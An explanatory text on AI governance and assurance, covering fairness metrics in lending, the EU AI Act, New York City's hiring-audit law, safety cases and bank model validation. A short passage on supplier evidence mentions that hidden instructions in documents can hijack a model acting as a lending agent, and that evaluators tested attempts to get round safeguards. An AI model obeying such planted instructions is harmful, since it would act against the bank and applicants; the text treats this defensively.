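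Laws can also change before they take effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 that would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed it, a federal court suspended its enforcement, and in May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement. The original will never take effect, according to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

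### From a principle to a record

To make an ethical principle checkable, an organisation has to turn it into a measurable requirement, choose a test, set a threshold, name someone responsible for it and keep a record. A bank might do this for fairness in mortgage lending, for example.

| Link in the chain | The bank's version |
|---|---|
| Principle | We treat applicants fairly |
| Measurable requirement | The model wrongly refuses creditworthy people at a similar rate in every ethnic group |
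| Test | Run the model on past loans whose outcomes the bank knows, and compare the groups |
| Threshold | The rates differ by no more than two percentage points |
| Owner | The head of mortgage lending, who must suspend the model if it fails |
| Record | The model's version, the data, the result, the date, and who accepted or disputed the result |

A mistake at any step can make the rest useless. The requirement may measure the wrong thing, as when an American health algorithm used patients' costs to stand in for medical need. A test on a bank's past loans also reveals little about the kind of applicant the bank used to refuse, because those applicants never received loans.

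The bank also can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which extended the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The threshold has to suit the amount of data. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 5% of creditworthy people in both groups, and the test includes 1,000 creditworthy people from each. Chance alone will produce a gap of more than 1.9 points in about one test in twenty, so a fair model could come close to failing. With 4,000 creditworthy people from each group, the corresponding gap is about one point.

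The owner of a requirement needs the power to act on a failed test, so a data scientist who can report the failure but cannot suspend the model does not effectively own the requirement. The record lets an outsider check whether the bank set its threshold before seeing the result and what the owner did after a failure.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

The bank in this example compares false alarms, or refusals of people who would have repaid. It could instead compare precision, the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, or the miss rate, the share of defaulters whom the model approves. Each seems a reasonable measure of fairness. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the three cannot all be equal across groups with different default rates, unless the model never refuses anyone who would repay. Her paper was about predicting reoffending,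 but the same arithmetic applies to loans.

Suppose two groups each have 2,000 applicants. In group A, 20% would default, and in group B, 40% would. The model has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 25% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 400 | 800 |
| Would repay | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Defaulters the model refuses (75%) | 300 | 600 |
| All refusals, if 80% are defaulters | 375 | 750 |
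| Refusals of people who would repay | 75 | 150 |
| False-alarm rate | 75 ÷ 1,600 = 4.7% | 150 ÷ 1,200 = 12.5% |

Chouldechova's identity expresses the same calculation in general form:

FPR = [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] × [ (1 − PPV) / PPV ] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-alarm rate, *p* the default rate, PPV the precision and FNR the miss rate. To derive the identity, take a group of *N* applicants, of whom *pN* would default. The model rejects (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For each defaulter it rejects, it also rejects (1 − PPV)/PPV people who would repay. At a precision of 80%, that is one person who would repay for every four defaulters. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would repay gives the identity.

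If precision and miss rates are equal, the groups differ only in *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for group A and 0.67 for group B, so group B's false-alarm rate is 2.67 times as high. A better model reduces the harm but leaves this ratio unchanged. With a precision of 95% and a miss rate of 10% for both groups, the false-alarm rates would be 1.2% and 3.2%. Removing ethnicity from the inputs would not change the ratio either, because the identity holds however the model produces its predictions.

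The bank can therefore equalise any two of the measures, but the third will differ. The table keeps group A's figures fixed and shows what each choice would mean for group B.

| Equal in both groups | Measure that differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | False-alarm rate | 4.7% | 12.5% |
| Precision and false-alarm rate | Miss rate | 25% | 71.9% |
| Miss rate and false-alarm rate | Precision | 80% | 91.4% |

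In the first row, refused applicants in both groups are equally likely to have defaulted if given a loan, but creditworthy people in group B are more likely to be refused because of how others in their group behave. In the second, creditworthy people in both groups are equally likely to be refused, but the bank lends to 72% of the people in group B who will default, some of whom may lose their homes. In the third, both error rates match across the groups, but a refused applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to have been creditworthy as one from group B. Achieving the third row's results also requires a model that works better for group B than the one in the first row, and the bank may not be able to build it.

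No calculation can settle which of these outcomes is fairest, but Chouldechova shows how to convert a gap in error rates into a gap in penalties. If a wrong refusal costs a family £2,000 because it must borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, the average loss across all creditworthy families is £94 in group A and £250 in group B. A bank could use such figures to explain its choice to the people who will bear the cost.

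Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, the risk score in the *Loomis* case. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. She showed that both claims could be true, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. She calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

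Someone also has to decide whether to accept the base rates. If a bank used to charge group B higher interest, the extra cost may have caused some of the group's defaults. A requirement that takes the recorded default rate as given would then carry the effects of the old policy into the new model.

### What the main frameworks require

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation assigns roles and sets policies. Under "map", it describes the system's purpose, its setting and the people it may affect. Under "measure", it tests for problems such as bias and weak security, and explains and documents the model. Under "manage", it decides what to do about the risks, including whether to switch the system off. The framework covers explainability, robustness and ethical standards, but it does not prescribe how much risk to accept.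 Two banks could follow it closely while one allows a gap of two percentage points in false-alarm rates between groups and the other allows ten.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard published in December 2023, requires an organisation to write an AI policy, allocate responsibilities, and assess both the risks of its systems and their effects on people. The organisation must then select controls, justify leaving out any that the standard lists, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. The controls include testing systems and giving users information about them, so the standard addresses both robustness and explanation through governance.

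An outside body can certify that an organisation manages AI in this way, but the certificate does not cover the accuracy or fairness of any particular model. A hospital that mistakes a supplier's certificate for evidence that a sepsis alarm detects sepsis could trust the alarm more, even if the supplier had never tested it on patients like the hospital's own.

The AI Act goes further because it is law. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes credit scoring and many medical devices. Suppliers are mainly responsible for meeting them. For a large company, the fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

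| Article | What it requires | Main layer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life, with tests against metrics and thresholds defined in advance | Governance and robustness |
| 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, with checks for bias | Governance and robustness |
| 11 | Technical documents that allow authorities to assess compliance | Governance |
| 12 | Automatic logs of events while the system runs | Governance |
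| 13 | Enough transparency for deployers to interpret outputs, with instructions that state accuracy and limits | Explanation |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system, override it and stop it | Governance and explanation |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against poisoned data and altered inputs | Robustness |

These articles nearly match the chain from principle to record, but they let the supplier set the threshold. Article 9 requires thresholds "appropriate" to the system's purpose but gives no number, and Article 10 does not specify which measure of fairness takes priority. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough, because the bias can persist after training. Article 13 covers information for the deployer, so a refused applicant would instead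 rely on Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus delayed them. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those that assess credit, is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A mortgage model would therefore come under the duties eight months before a sepsis alarm that counts as a medical device, and nobody can yet measure the requirements' effect on either system.

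The Act will not cover the targeting system, because Article 2 excludes AI marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public or private organisation. If a civilian police force later uses an army's image-recognition system, the Act covers that use. For military uses, armed forces rely on other law and on their own ethical principles.

### Whether principles can work without enforcement

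By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled the established principles of medical ethics. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that this resemblance gave the AI principles undeserved credibility. Medical principles influence doctors because medicine has institutions that support those principles, and AI development has few equivalent institutions.

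The first difference is whose interests take priority. Doctors share the aim of promoting a patient's health and have a recognised duty to act in that patient's interest. A developer's company has its main duty to shareholders, and a borrower who is refused a loan is often not its customer. Hospitals also face commercial pressure, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation prevents them from putting profit ahead of patients' welfare.

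Medicine also has a long record of failures that led to specific duties. The abuses of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study, for example, led to an American law and a report on research ethics in the 1970s. AI developers come from many professions and may never see the people their systems harm, so they have no comparable account of what a good developer does.

Medicine has also developed ways to turn principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and precedents. In AI, people can agree on "fairness" while meaning incompatible things, and the disagreement emerges only when someone has to build the system. The three rows of the bank's table are an example. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for turning principles into practice, found a large gap between the two, made wider by subjective interpretation and a lack of standardisation.

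Mittelstadt's fourth difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled by a professional association can usually carry on working. He cites a meta-analysis in which codes of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. Signing up to vague principles costs a company nothing and may immediately improve its reputation, so people can come to trust the company even if it is no more trustworthy than before.

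The argument is strongest against developers who regulate themselves. It applies less well to hospitals that use AI, because their doctors keep their professional duties when they use it. The AI Act will also supply some of the legal accountability that was missing in 2019, although it does not oblige suppliers to put the interests of patients or borrowers first. Mittelstadt wanted binding accountability and suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems. He also wanted ethics to cover whole organisations and their business models, because focusing on individual developers ignores the question of whether a company should build the system at all.

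Raji and colleagues' *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) cites Mittelstadt's work and accepts that principles are often vague and provide little accountability, but argues that an organisation can still use its declared principles as a standard for internal audit. Before a system goes live, auditors examine how it could fail to meet each principle. For the mortgage model, they would start with a possible failure, such as "the model wrongly refuses more creditworthy people in one group", then look for evidence of it and ask who could stop the launch.

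This answers much of Mittelstadt's complaint about missing methods. Internal auditors can also often see code and training data that outsiders cannot. But they work for the organisation they audit, so a manager under deadline pressure can overrule them unless they can block a launch or report to someone outside management. An audit against declared principles may also miss harms the principles don't cover.

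### New York City's hiring law

New York City provides the clearest evidence of what happens when a law requires audits. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers that use it must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the software.

The audit reports impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. American regulators have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, suggests possible discrimination. In the lending example, the model approves 81.25% of group A and 62.5% of group B, a ratio of 0.77. A hiring tool with the same figures would fall below 0.8 even though its precision and miss rates were equal for both groups.

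For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if looking for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers, notices to candidates from 13, and both from only 11.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer without a published audit might have no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be breaking the law. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was mostly employers that recruit Cornell University graduates,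 so it is weaker evidence about lower-paid work.

Later counts also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public report they could find up to early November 2024. The 44 reports covered 116 audits and included audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

The published results in *Null Compliance* included only nine impact ratios below 0.8, out of 386, but people who worked in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that line. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The reports also omitted a fifth of the ratios, as the city's rules allow when groups are too small. Most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups.

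Employers have a reason to withhold bad audit results. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require employers to act when an audit finds a disparity, but a poor result can still help someone sue under other discrimination laws. The city's penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client that hiding the audit is cheaper than publishing it. New York State strengthened the legal basis for such lawsuits in December 2025, while the federal government told its agencies to give them low priority, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

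The quality of the audits is also uncertain. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, and *Null Compliance* reports that they and their auditors usually lack direct access to the supplier's model and training data.

An audit by the New York State Comptroller, covering July 2023 to June 2025, later showed that the city had barely enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. That department had checked 32 published bias audits and identified one problem, whereas the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems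 in the same 32. The Comptroller's newsletter *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025) adds that the department had particular trouble detecting breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

The law did lead some employers to stop using the tools. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it had stopped using them for jobs in New York City but kept them elsewhere, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had also withdrawn them. It is not known whether candidates benefited, because employers do not have to audit the human recruiters who replaced the tools.

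The city has had a similar problem with its own AI. In a 2026 follow-up audit, the state found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a system that relies on agencies to report which tools they use, so here too the organisation being inspected decides what the inspector sees.

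Enforcement may now improve. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. Even with more inspectors, it would struggle to identify employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt. To help find them, the city could require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why the law does not apply to its tools. Inspectors could then check a random sample of those statements, and researchers could calculate how many employers comply.

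## Methods for combining the three layers

Organisations use four main methods to combine the three layers: risk tiering, approval gates, the three lines model and the assurance case. Many use more than one. The methods are also meant to prevent omissions, since a bank or hospital can skip explanations, tests or ethical review if it never asks whether a system needs them. A New York employer similarly avoids the hiring law's audit when it wrongly considers itself exempt.

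### Risk tiering

Risk tiering ties the depth of scrutiny to the harm that a wrong output could do. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe the same principle in safety engineering: the more critical, novel and uncertain a system and its setting are, the more detailed the argument and evidence should be. An organisation can apply it in four steps:

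1. List every use of AI, including features that arrive with a software update.
2. Rate each use by the worst harm it could plausibly do, how many people it affects and whether anyone could undo the harm.
3. Assign the use to a tier with minimum requirements for each layer.
4. Rate the use again whenever its purpose, users or powers change.

A bank with three tiers might set these minimums.

| Tier and example | Explanation | Robustness | Governance |
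|---|---|---|---|
| Low: drafting minutes of meetings | A label that says AI wrote the draft | The supplier's own tests | A manager's approval |
| Medium: sorting complaints by urgency | The phrases that raised a complaint's priority | Tests on the bank's past complaints | A yearly check by risk staff |
| High: refusing mortgages | Reasons that staff can confirm by rerunning the model | Subgroup tests, a simulated recession, red-teaming | Independent validation and an owner who can suspend the model |

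The tier depends on how a model is used, so the same language model could be in the low tier when it drafts minutes and in the high tier when it summarises an applicant's file for a loan officer.

Tiering depends on honest ratings, but a project's owner can save months of work by rating it low. Staff outside the project should therefore set the ratings, or at least recheck a sample of the lowest ones. Uses also change after a tool is rated. For example, managers may start to ignore every complaint that the sorting tool marks as minor. The tool then determines who gets an answer, although nobody rated it for that use.

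### Approval gates

An approval gate is a point in a system's life that it cannot pass until a named person accepts specified evidence. For a sepsis alarm, a hospital might use five:

1. At the design gate, the hospital decides whether it wants the alarm at all, lists the ways it could harm patients and sets thresholds for each layer.
2. At validation, people who did not develop the alarm check it against those thresholds.
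3. At release, the hospital reviews a trial on its own wards with its own staff.
4. During monitoring, the owner regularly decides whether the alarm can stay in use.
5. At retirement, the hospital confirms that it has a replacement, has kept the records that a complaint might require, and has staff who can still recognise sepsis unaided.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method from the University of York that covers most of these gates. The method requires a log showing that the people who verified a model worked independently of its developers. In one example of a trial, a system for diagnosing eye disease advises clinicians for six months while they continue to make the decisions. If a test fails, the team may have to go back to the data or even the original requirements. The team repeats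 the deployment steps for every update.

AMLAS also requires deployers to monitor the assumptions behind the tests. If developers tested a car's pedestrian detector only in daylight, the car has to measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark. A hospital could similarly suspend the alarm for any ward whose patients differ too much from those in the trial. AMLAS ends with deployment, so a hospital that follows it has to design the retirement gate itself.

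Thresholds belong at the design gate, because by the time of release the hospital has paid the supplier and trained its nurses.

### The three lines model

The three lines model, which *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) adapts from the Institute of Internal Auditors, divides the work among three groups of staff. The first line is the department that develops and operates the system, the second is the risk management department that checks the first, and the third is internal audit, which independently examines both.

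Work on a mortgage model might go as follows. First-line developers build the model, test it and choose an explanation method. Second-line validators repeat the important tests, run some of their own and can block the launch. Internal auditors check whether the validators did what they reported and whether any blocked model went live anyway, but they do not usually retest the model. They take their findings to the board's audit committee, so the head of lending cannot suppress them.

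In a bank, each line of defence (developers, validators and auditors) works on explainability, robustness and ethics. If each line handled only one of these layers, nobody would check its work.

The second and third lines, validators and auditors, get much of their information from the developers in the first. If the developers' data leaves out all the applicants the bank refused in the past, validators who reuse that data will miss the gap, and so will auditors who read only the validators' report. A small hospital may also be unable to staff all three lines, but it could hire outside validators or share them with other hospitals.

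### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out in writing why a system's results, taken together, justify using it. A system can pass every gate and meet every requirement without anyone having recorded that reasoning. When an assurance case concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case. Habli and colleagues trace the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil and gas followed after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion. In these industries, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue, with evidence, that it has met the goal.

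AMLAS applies this approach to a machine learning component in six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers work out how the component could contribute to harm and which safety requirements it must therefore meet.
2. Requirements: they turn these into measurable targets, such as a minimum detection rate.
3. Data: developers specify, collect and check data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Learning: they train the model and test it.
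5. Verification: independent staff test it on data that the developers did not use, or prove properties of it mathematically.
6. Deployment: engineers install it in the wider system, test realistic scenarios and monitor the assumptions.

Each stage ends with a written part of the argument. The full process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which builds a safety case for a car's emergency braking system.

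AMLAS covers the machine-learning component and takes the wider system's safety requirements as given, including how much risk is acceptable. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS's component requirements always concern performance and robustness. Explanation is used during verification. For the eye-disease system, Hawkins and colleagues suggest showing clinicians the system's map of the retina without its diagnosis, to test whether they can interpret the map. AMLAS alone does not address most ethical questions.

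The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument, which Habli and colleagues at York published in 2025, places AMLAS inside a larger case. The top level is an ethical argument that the benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone the system affects. One of its claims is that no group bears the risk without any of the benefit. A hospital model that identified unprofitable patients so that managers could turn them away would not meet this condition, however accurate its predictions. The next level is an argument about the whole system, including its staff and back-up equipment, and the level below that is an argument about the model. General-purpose models get a separate argument about dangerous capabilities. Explanation falls mainly under a supporting argument about transparency, which covers whether each explanation suits the person who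 receives it.

Habli and colleagues give an example that connects a danger to patients with a change in a model's training. The model recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure in sepsis. A sudden change of dose can harm a patient, and the model recommended one (a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute) in 35% of cases. Clinicians had made such changes in 3% of the same cases. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the loss that training minimises:

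*λ* × max(|*V*| − 0.75, 0)

*V* is the change from the previous dose and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. A change of 0.5 has no penalty, while a change of 1.75 has a penalty of *λ*. The model also received the relative change in dose as an input. After retraining, it recommended sudden changes in 8% of cases. That is a large improvement but still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and it does not show whether more patients would survive.

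Habli and colleagues concede that little robust evidence shows that safety cases work as a method of regulation, and that organisations adopt them because they look sensible. A case can also become a paper exercise, a danger highlighted in the review they cite, which followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Someone whose job is to write a case for a system will look for evidence in its favour, so a useful case also states its writers' doubts.

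### A small assurance case

Suppose a hospital wants to use a sepsis alarm. Its top claim might be that this version of the alarm is acceptable for nurses to use with adults on the general wards until next June. The table gives one sub-claim for each layer, with invented evidence.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation: nurses can check the reasons for an alert | Each alert lists the readings that raised the score; in a simulation, nurses dismissed 70% of false alerts and 5% of true ones | Nurses in the simulation had no other patients waiting |
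| Robustness: the alarm detects at least 80% of sepsis cases in every age group | In a six-month silent trial, the lowest result for any age group was 84% | The trial ran from April to September, so it included no winter infections |
| Governance: someone will stop the alarm if it gets worse | A named consultant can switch it off and has practised doing so | The same consultant recommended buying it |

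The hospital can turn each doubt into a condition for using the alarm. For example, it could review the alarm weekly from November to February and switch it off if the detection rate falls below 80%. It could also give a second doctor, who had no part in the purchase, the power to stop the alarm's use. If the hospital could not measure the detection rate during the winter, the doubt would remain and the hospital would have to decide whether to accept the risk.

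The sub-claims also depend on one another. The hospital may have set a sensitive threshold, which produces many false alerts, because the simulation showed that nurses could dismiss most of them. If busy nurses dismiss far more than 5% of true alerts, the threshold needs to change even though the alarm itself has not changed. A folder of separate reports would not show this connection.

### How explanations and tests can correct each other

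In 2020, researchers reported AI models that apparently detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models to investigate what the models had learned. Their first dataset resembled the ones behind the published models. Its 408 images of COVID-19 came mostly from figures in scientific papers, while its 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. A model could therefore do well just by recognising where an image came from.

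The models performed well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The researchers tried simpler models and a stricter definition of a positive X-ray, but the gap remained, and the tests did not show what caused it.

To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues drew heat maps. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. The maps alone were weak evidence because the method extends Integrated Gradients, which had shown weaknesses in randomisation tests, so they also edited the X-rays. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

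The explanations also revealed that patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, which the external tests had missed. A model that used position as a clue would therefore keep some of its advantage in Valencia. A hospital that relied only on an external test would have mistaken that advantage for an ability to detect the disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of the disease.

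Neither the tests nor the explanations could repair the data. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers recommended that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images, that clinicians help design the study, and that someone audit a model before using it elsewhere. These recommendations assign responsibilities, so they belong to governance. The models had probably done little harm by then. The university's Allen School (2021) quotes DeGrave as saying that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because hospitals feared liability and had laboratory tests.

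### Whether more layers mean more safety

The X-ray study is a good argument for using several layers, but how much they add depends on whether they miss different faults. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of faults, and the misses are independent. Then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1% of faults, pass all three. Now suppose instead that half of each layer's misses, or 5% of all faults, are the same faults. Those 5% pass all three layers, so about fifty times as many faults get through.

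More generally, let *m* be the share of faults that each layer misses and *β* the share of those misses that all three have in common. If the layers' other misses are independent, the share of faults that pass is

*βm* + (1 − *βm*) × [ (1 − *β*)*m* / (1 − *βm*) ]³

The first term represents the shared faults. The second is the chance that one of the remaining faults passes three independent checks. The results below use an *m* of 10%.

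| Share of misses in common (*β*) | Faults that pass all three layers, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 10% | 107 |
| 50% | 501 |

Even a 1% overlap doubles the number that pass. At 50%, where 501 pass, a fourth layer with the same blind spot would stop only about one of them, while reducing the overlap to 10% would stop nearly 400. An organisation whose layers share three weak points should therefore fix those before it adds another committee. These figures are hypothetical, and a deployer will rarely know its own *β*, but it can look for the common causes that raise *β*.

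Checks that rely on the same data can miss the same flaws. If the developers, the validators and the people who check explanations all use the same hospital's X-rays, none of them will notice what is peculiar to that hospital. Even data from elsewhere can have the same flaw, as happened with patients' positions in the X-ray study.

Dependence on one supplier is another source of common-cause failure. If one company sells the model, the software that explains it and the report on its testing, the same misunderstanding may affect all three. Habli and colleagues describe dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models as a common-cause failure, because they are a problem in any application. A bank that used one language model both to assess applicants and to review those assessments would have a similar weakness.

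A single deadline can weaken all three layers at once if testers drop the slow tests, reviewers skim the explanations, and the ethics committee receives the papers the night before it meets. A single manager can weaken the layers for longer. If the director whose bonus depends on the launch also sets the validators' budget and chairs the ethics committee, all three checks depend on that director's judgement.

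A deployer can reduce the overlap by giving validators data that the developers never saw and buying the test from a different company. It can also let reviewers postpone a launch and have them report to someone who does not benefit from the launch. To estimate roughly how often the layers fail together, the deployer can plant several known faults in a test copy of the system and record which layers catch each one.

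### What a deployer inherits from its supplier

Many deployers build on another company's general-purpose model, so part of their assurance case rests on evidence they did not produce. The supplier may publish a system card, which describes the model's tests, safeguards and known limits. It may also publish results from outside evaluators or its own safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that researchers at Britain's AISI have drafted templates, including one for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks.

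Most of this evidence concerns the model rather than any particular use of it. For example, Habli and colleagues describe how British and American government institutes evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The institutes tested its biological and cyber capabilities, its ability to develop software and AI, and how well its safeguards withstood attempts to get round them. A hospital would want to know that some of those attempts succeeded, but it could not learn from these tests whether the model summarises patients' notes correctly.

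On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six AI suppliers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each company to four levels of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. This resembles the three lines model, with an outside auditor in place of internal audit.

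The commitments are voluntary and create no new legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises part of the deal as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Two suppliers could therefore both claim an independent audit after very different amounts of work. Under the four commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditors' reports go to the supplier's board and are not promised to customers. The risks listed include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without authorisation, but not unfair refusals of credit or missed diagnoses.

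A bank that uses such a model as a lending agent would still have to find out the following for itself.

| Layer | What the supplier may be able to show | What the bank still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | How often the model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answers | Whether the reasons in a refusal letter match the ones that decided the case |
| Robustness | How often testers made a particular version misbehave | How often it fails with the bank's own documents, tools and customers |
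| Governance | Who at the supplier checks the controls | Who at the bank can stop the agent, and who answers to a wrongly refused applicant |

Supplier evidence can still save the bank work. If outside testers have found that hidden instructions in documents can hijack the model, the bank can start by limiting what the agent may do after reading an applicant's documents. The bank should record each supplier result in its assurance case as an assumption, along with the test conditions. Its contract can also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, because an update could invalidate both the supplier's results and the bank's own. After each change, the bank would rerun its tests before letting the agent handle another application.

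## How banks combine the layers

American banks have had formal guidance on checking their models since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

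SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples are mostly harms to the bank, such as losses and errors in its accounts. A bank loses money when its mortgage model approves someone who defaults. When the model rejects someone who would have repaid, the bank unknowingly forgoes some interest, but the applicant may lose the chance to buy a house. Separate American laws protect applicants from discrimination and give them a right to know why they were refused. A credit model therefore has to satisfy two sets of rules with different aims, and federal agencies loosened both in 2025 and 2026.

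### Building and validating the model

The team building a mortgage model first writes down what the model is for, since ranking applicants by risk requires different data and tests from setting their interest rates. The team then trains the model on past loans and tests it on loans held back from training. SR 26-2 also mentions out-of-time testing, which uses loans from a different period. If a model trained on loans from 2018 to 2022 does well on other loans from those years but worse on loans from 2023, the patterns it learned may already be out of date. Neither test covers applicants the bank refused, but the bank can partly fill that gap with credit records that show how they later handled loans from other lenders.

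Validators normally examine the model before its first use. They start with its conceptual soundness, or whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. With an older credit model, they could ask whether economic theory supported each input. A machine-learning model derives its relationships from the data, so there may be no theory to check. For such models, SR 26-2 says interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical.

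For example, validators might plot the model's estimated risk against the number of missed payments and find that the risk falls after the third. Loan officers may have approved the few borrowers in the data with four missed payments because those borrowers had large savings. The pattern is real, but applying it to anyone else would be dangerous. Validators can rerun the model to confirm what such a plot suggests.

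The next part of validation is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicted that 200 of 5,000 approved borrowers (4%) would default within two years, and 260 did. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(5,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 14, so 260 would be more than four standard deviations above the prediction. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. But a factory closure can cause many defaults at once, so validators have to find out whether the model was wrong or the local economy changed.

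This comparison also leaves out refused applicants, so a model that wrongly refused thousands of creditworthy people could pass it perfectly.

SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", in which objective experts analyse a model critically and get it changed where necessary. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. A critical validation report that managers ignore does not meet this standard. An internal auditor could check whether managers act on the reports by reading the last 20 and counting how many of the recommended changes the bank made.

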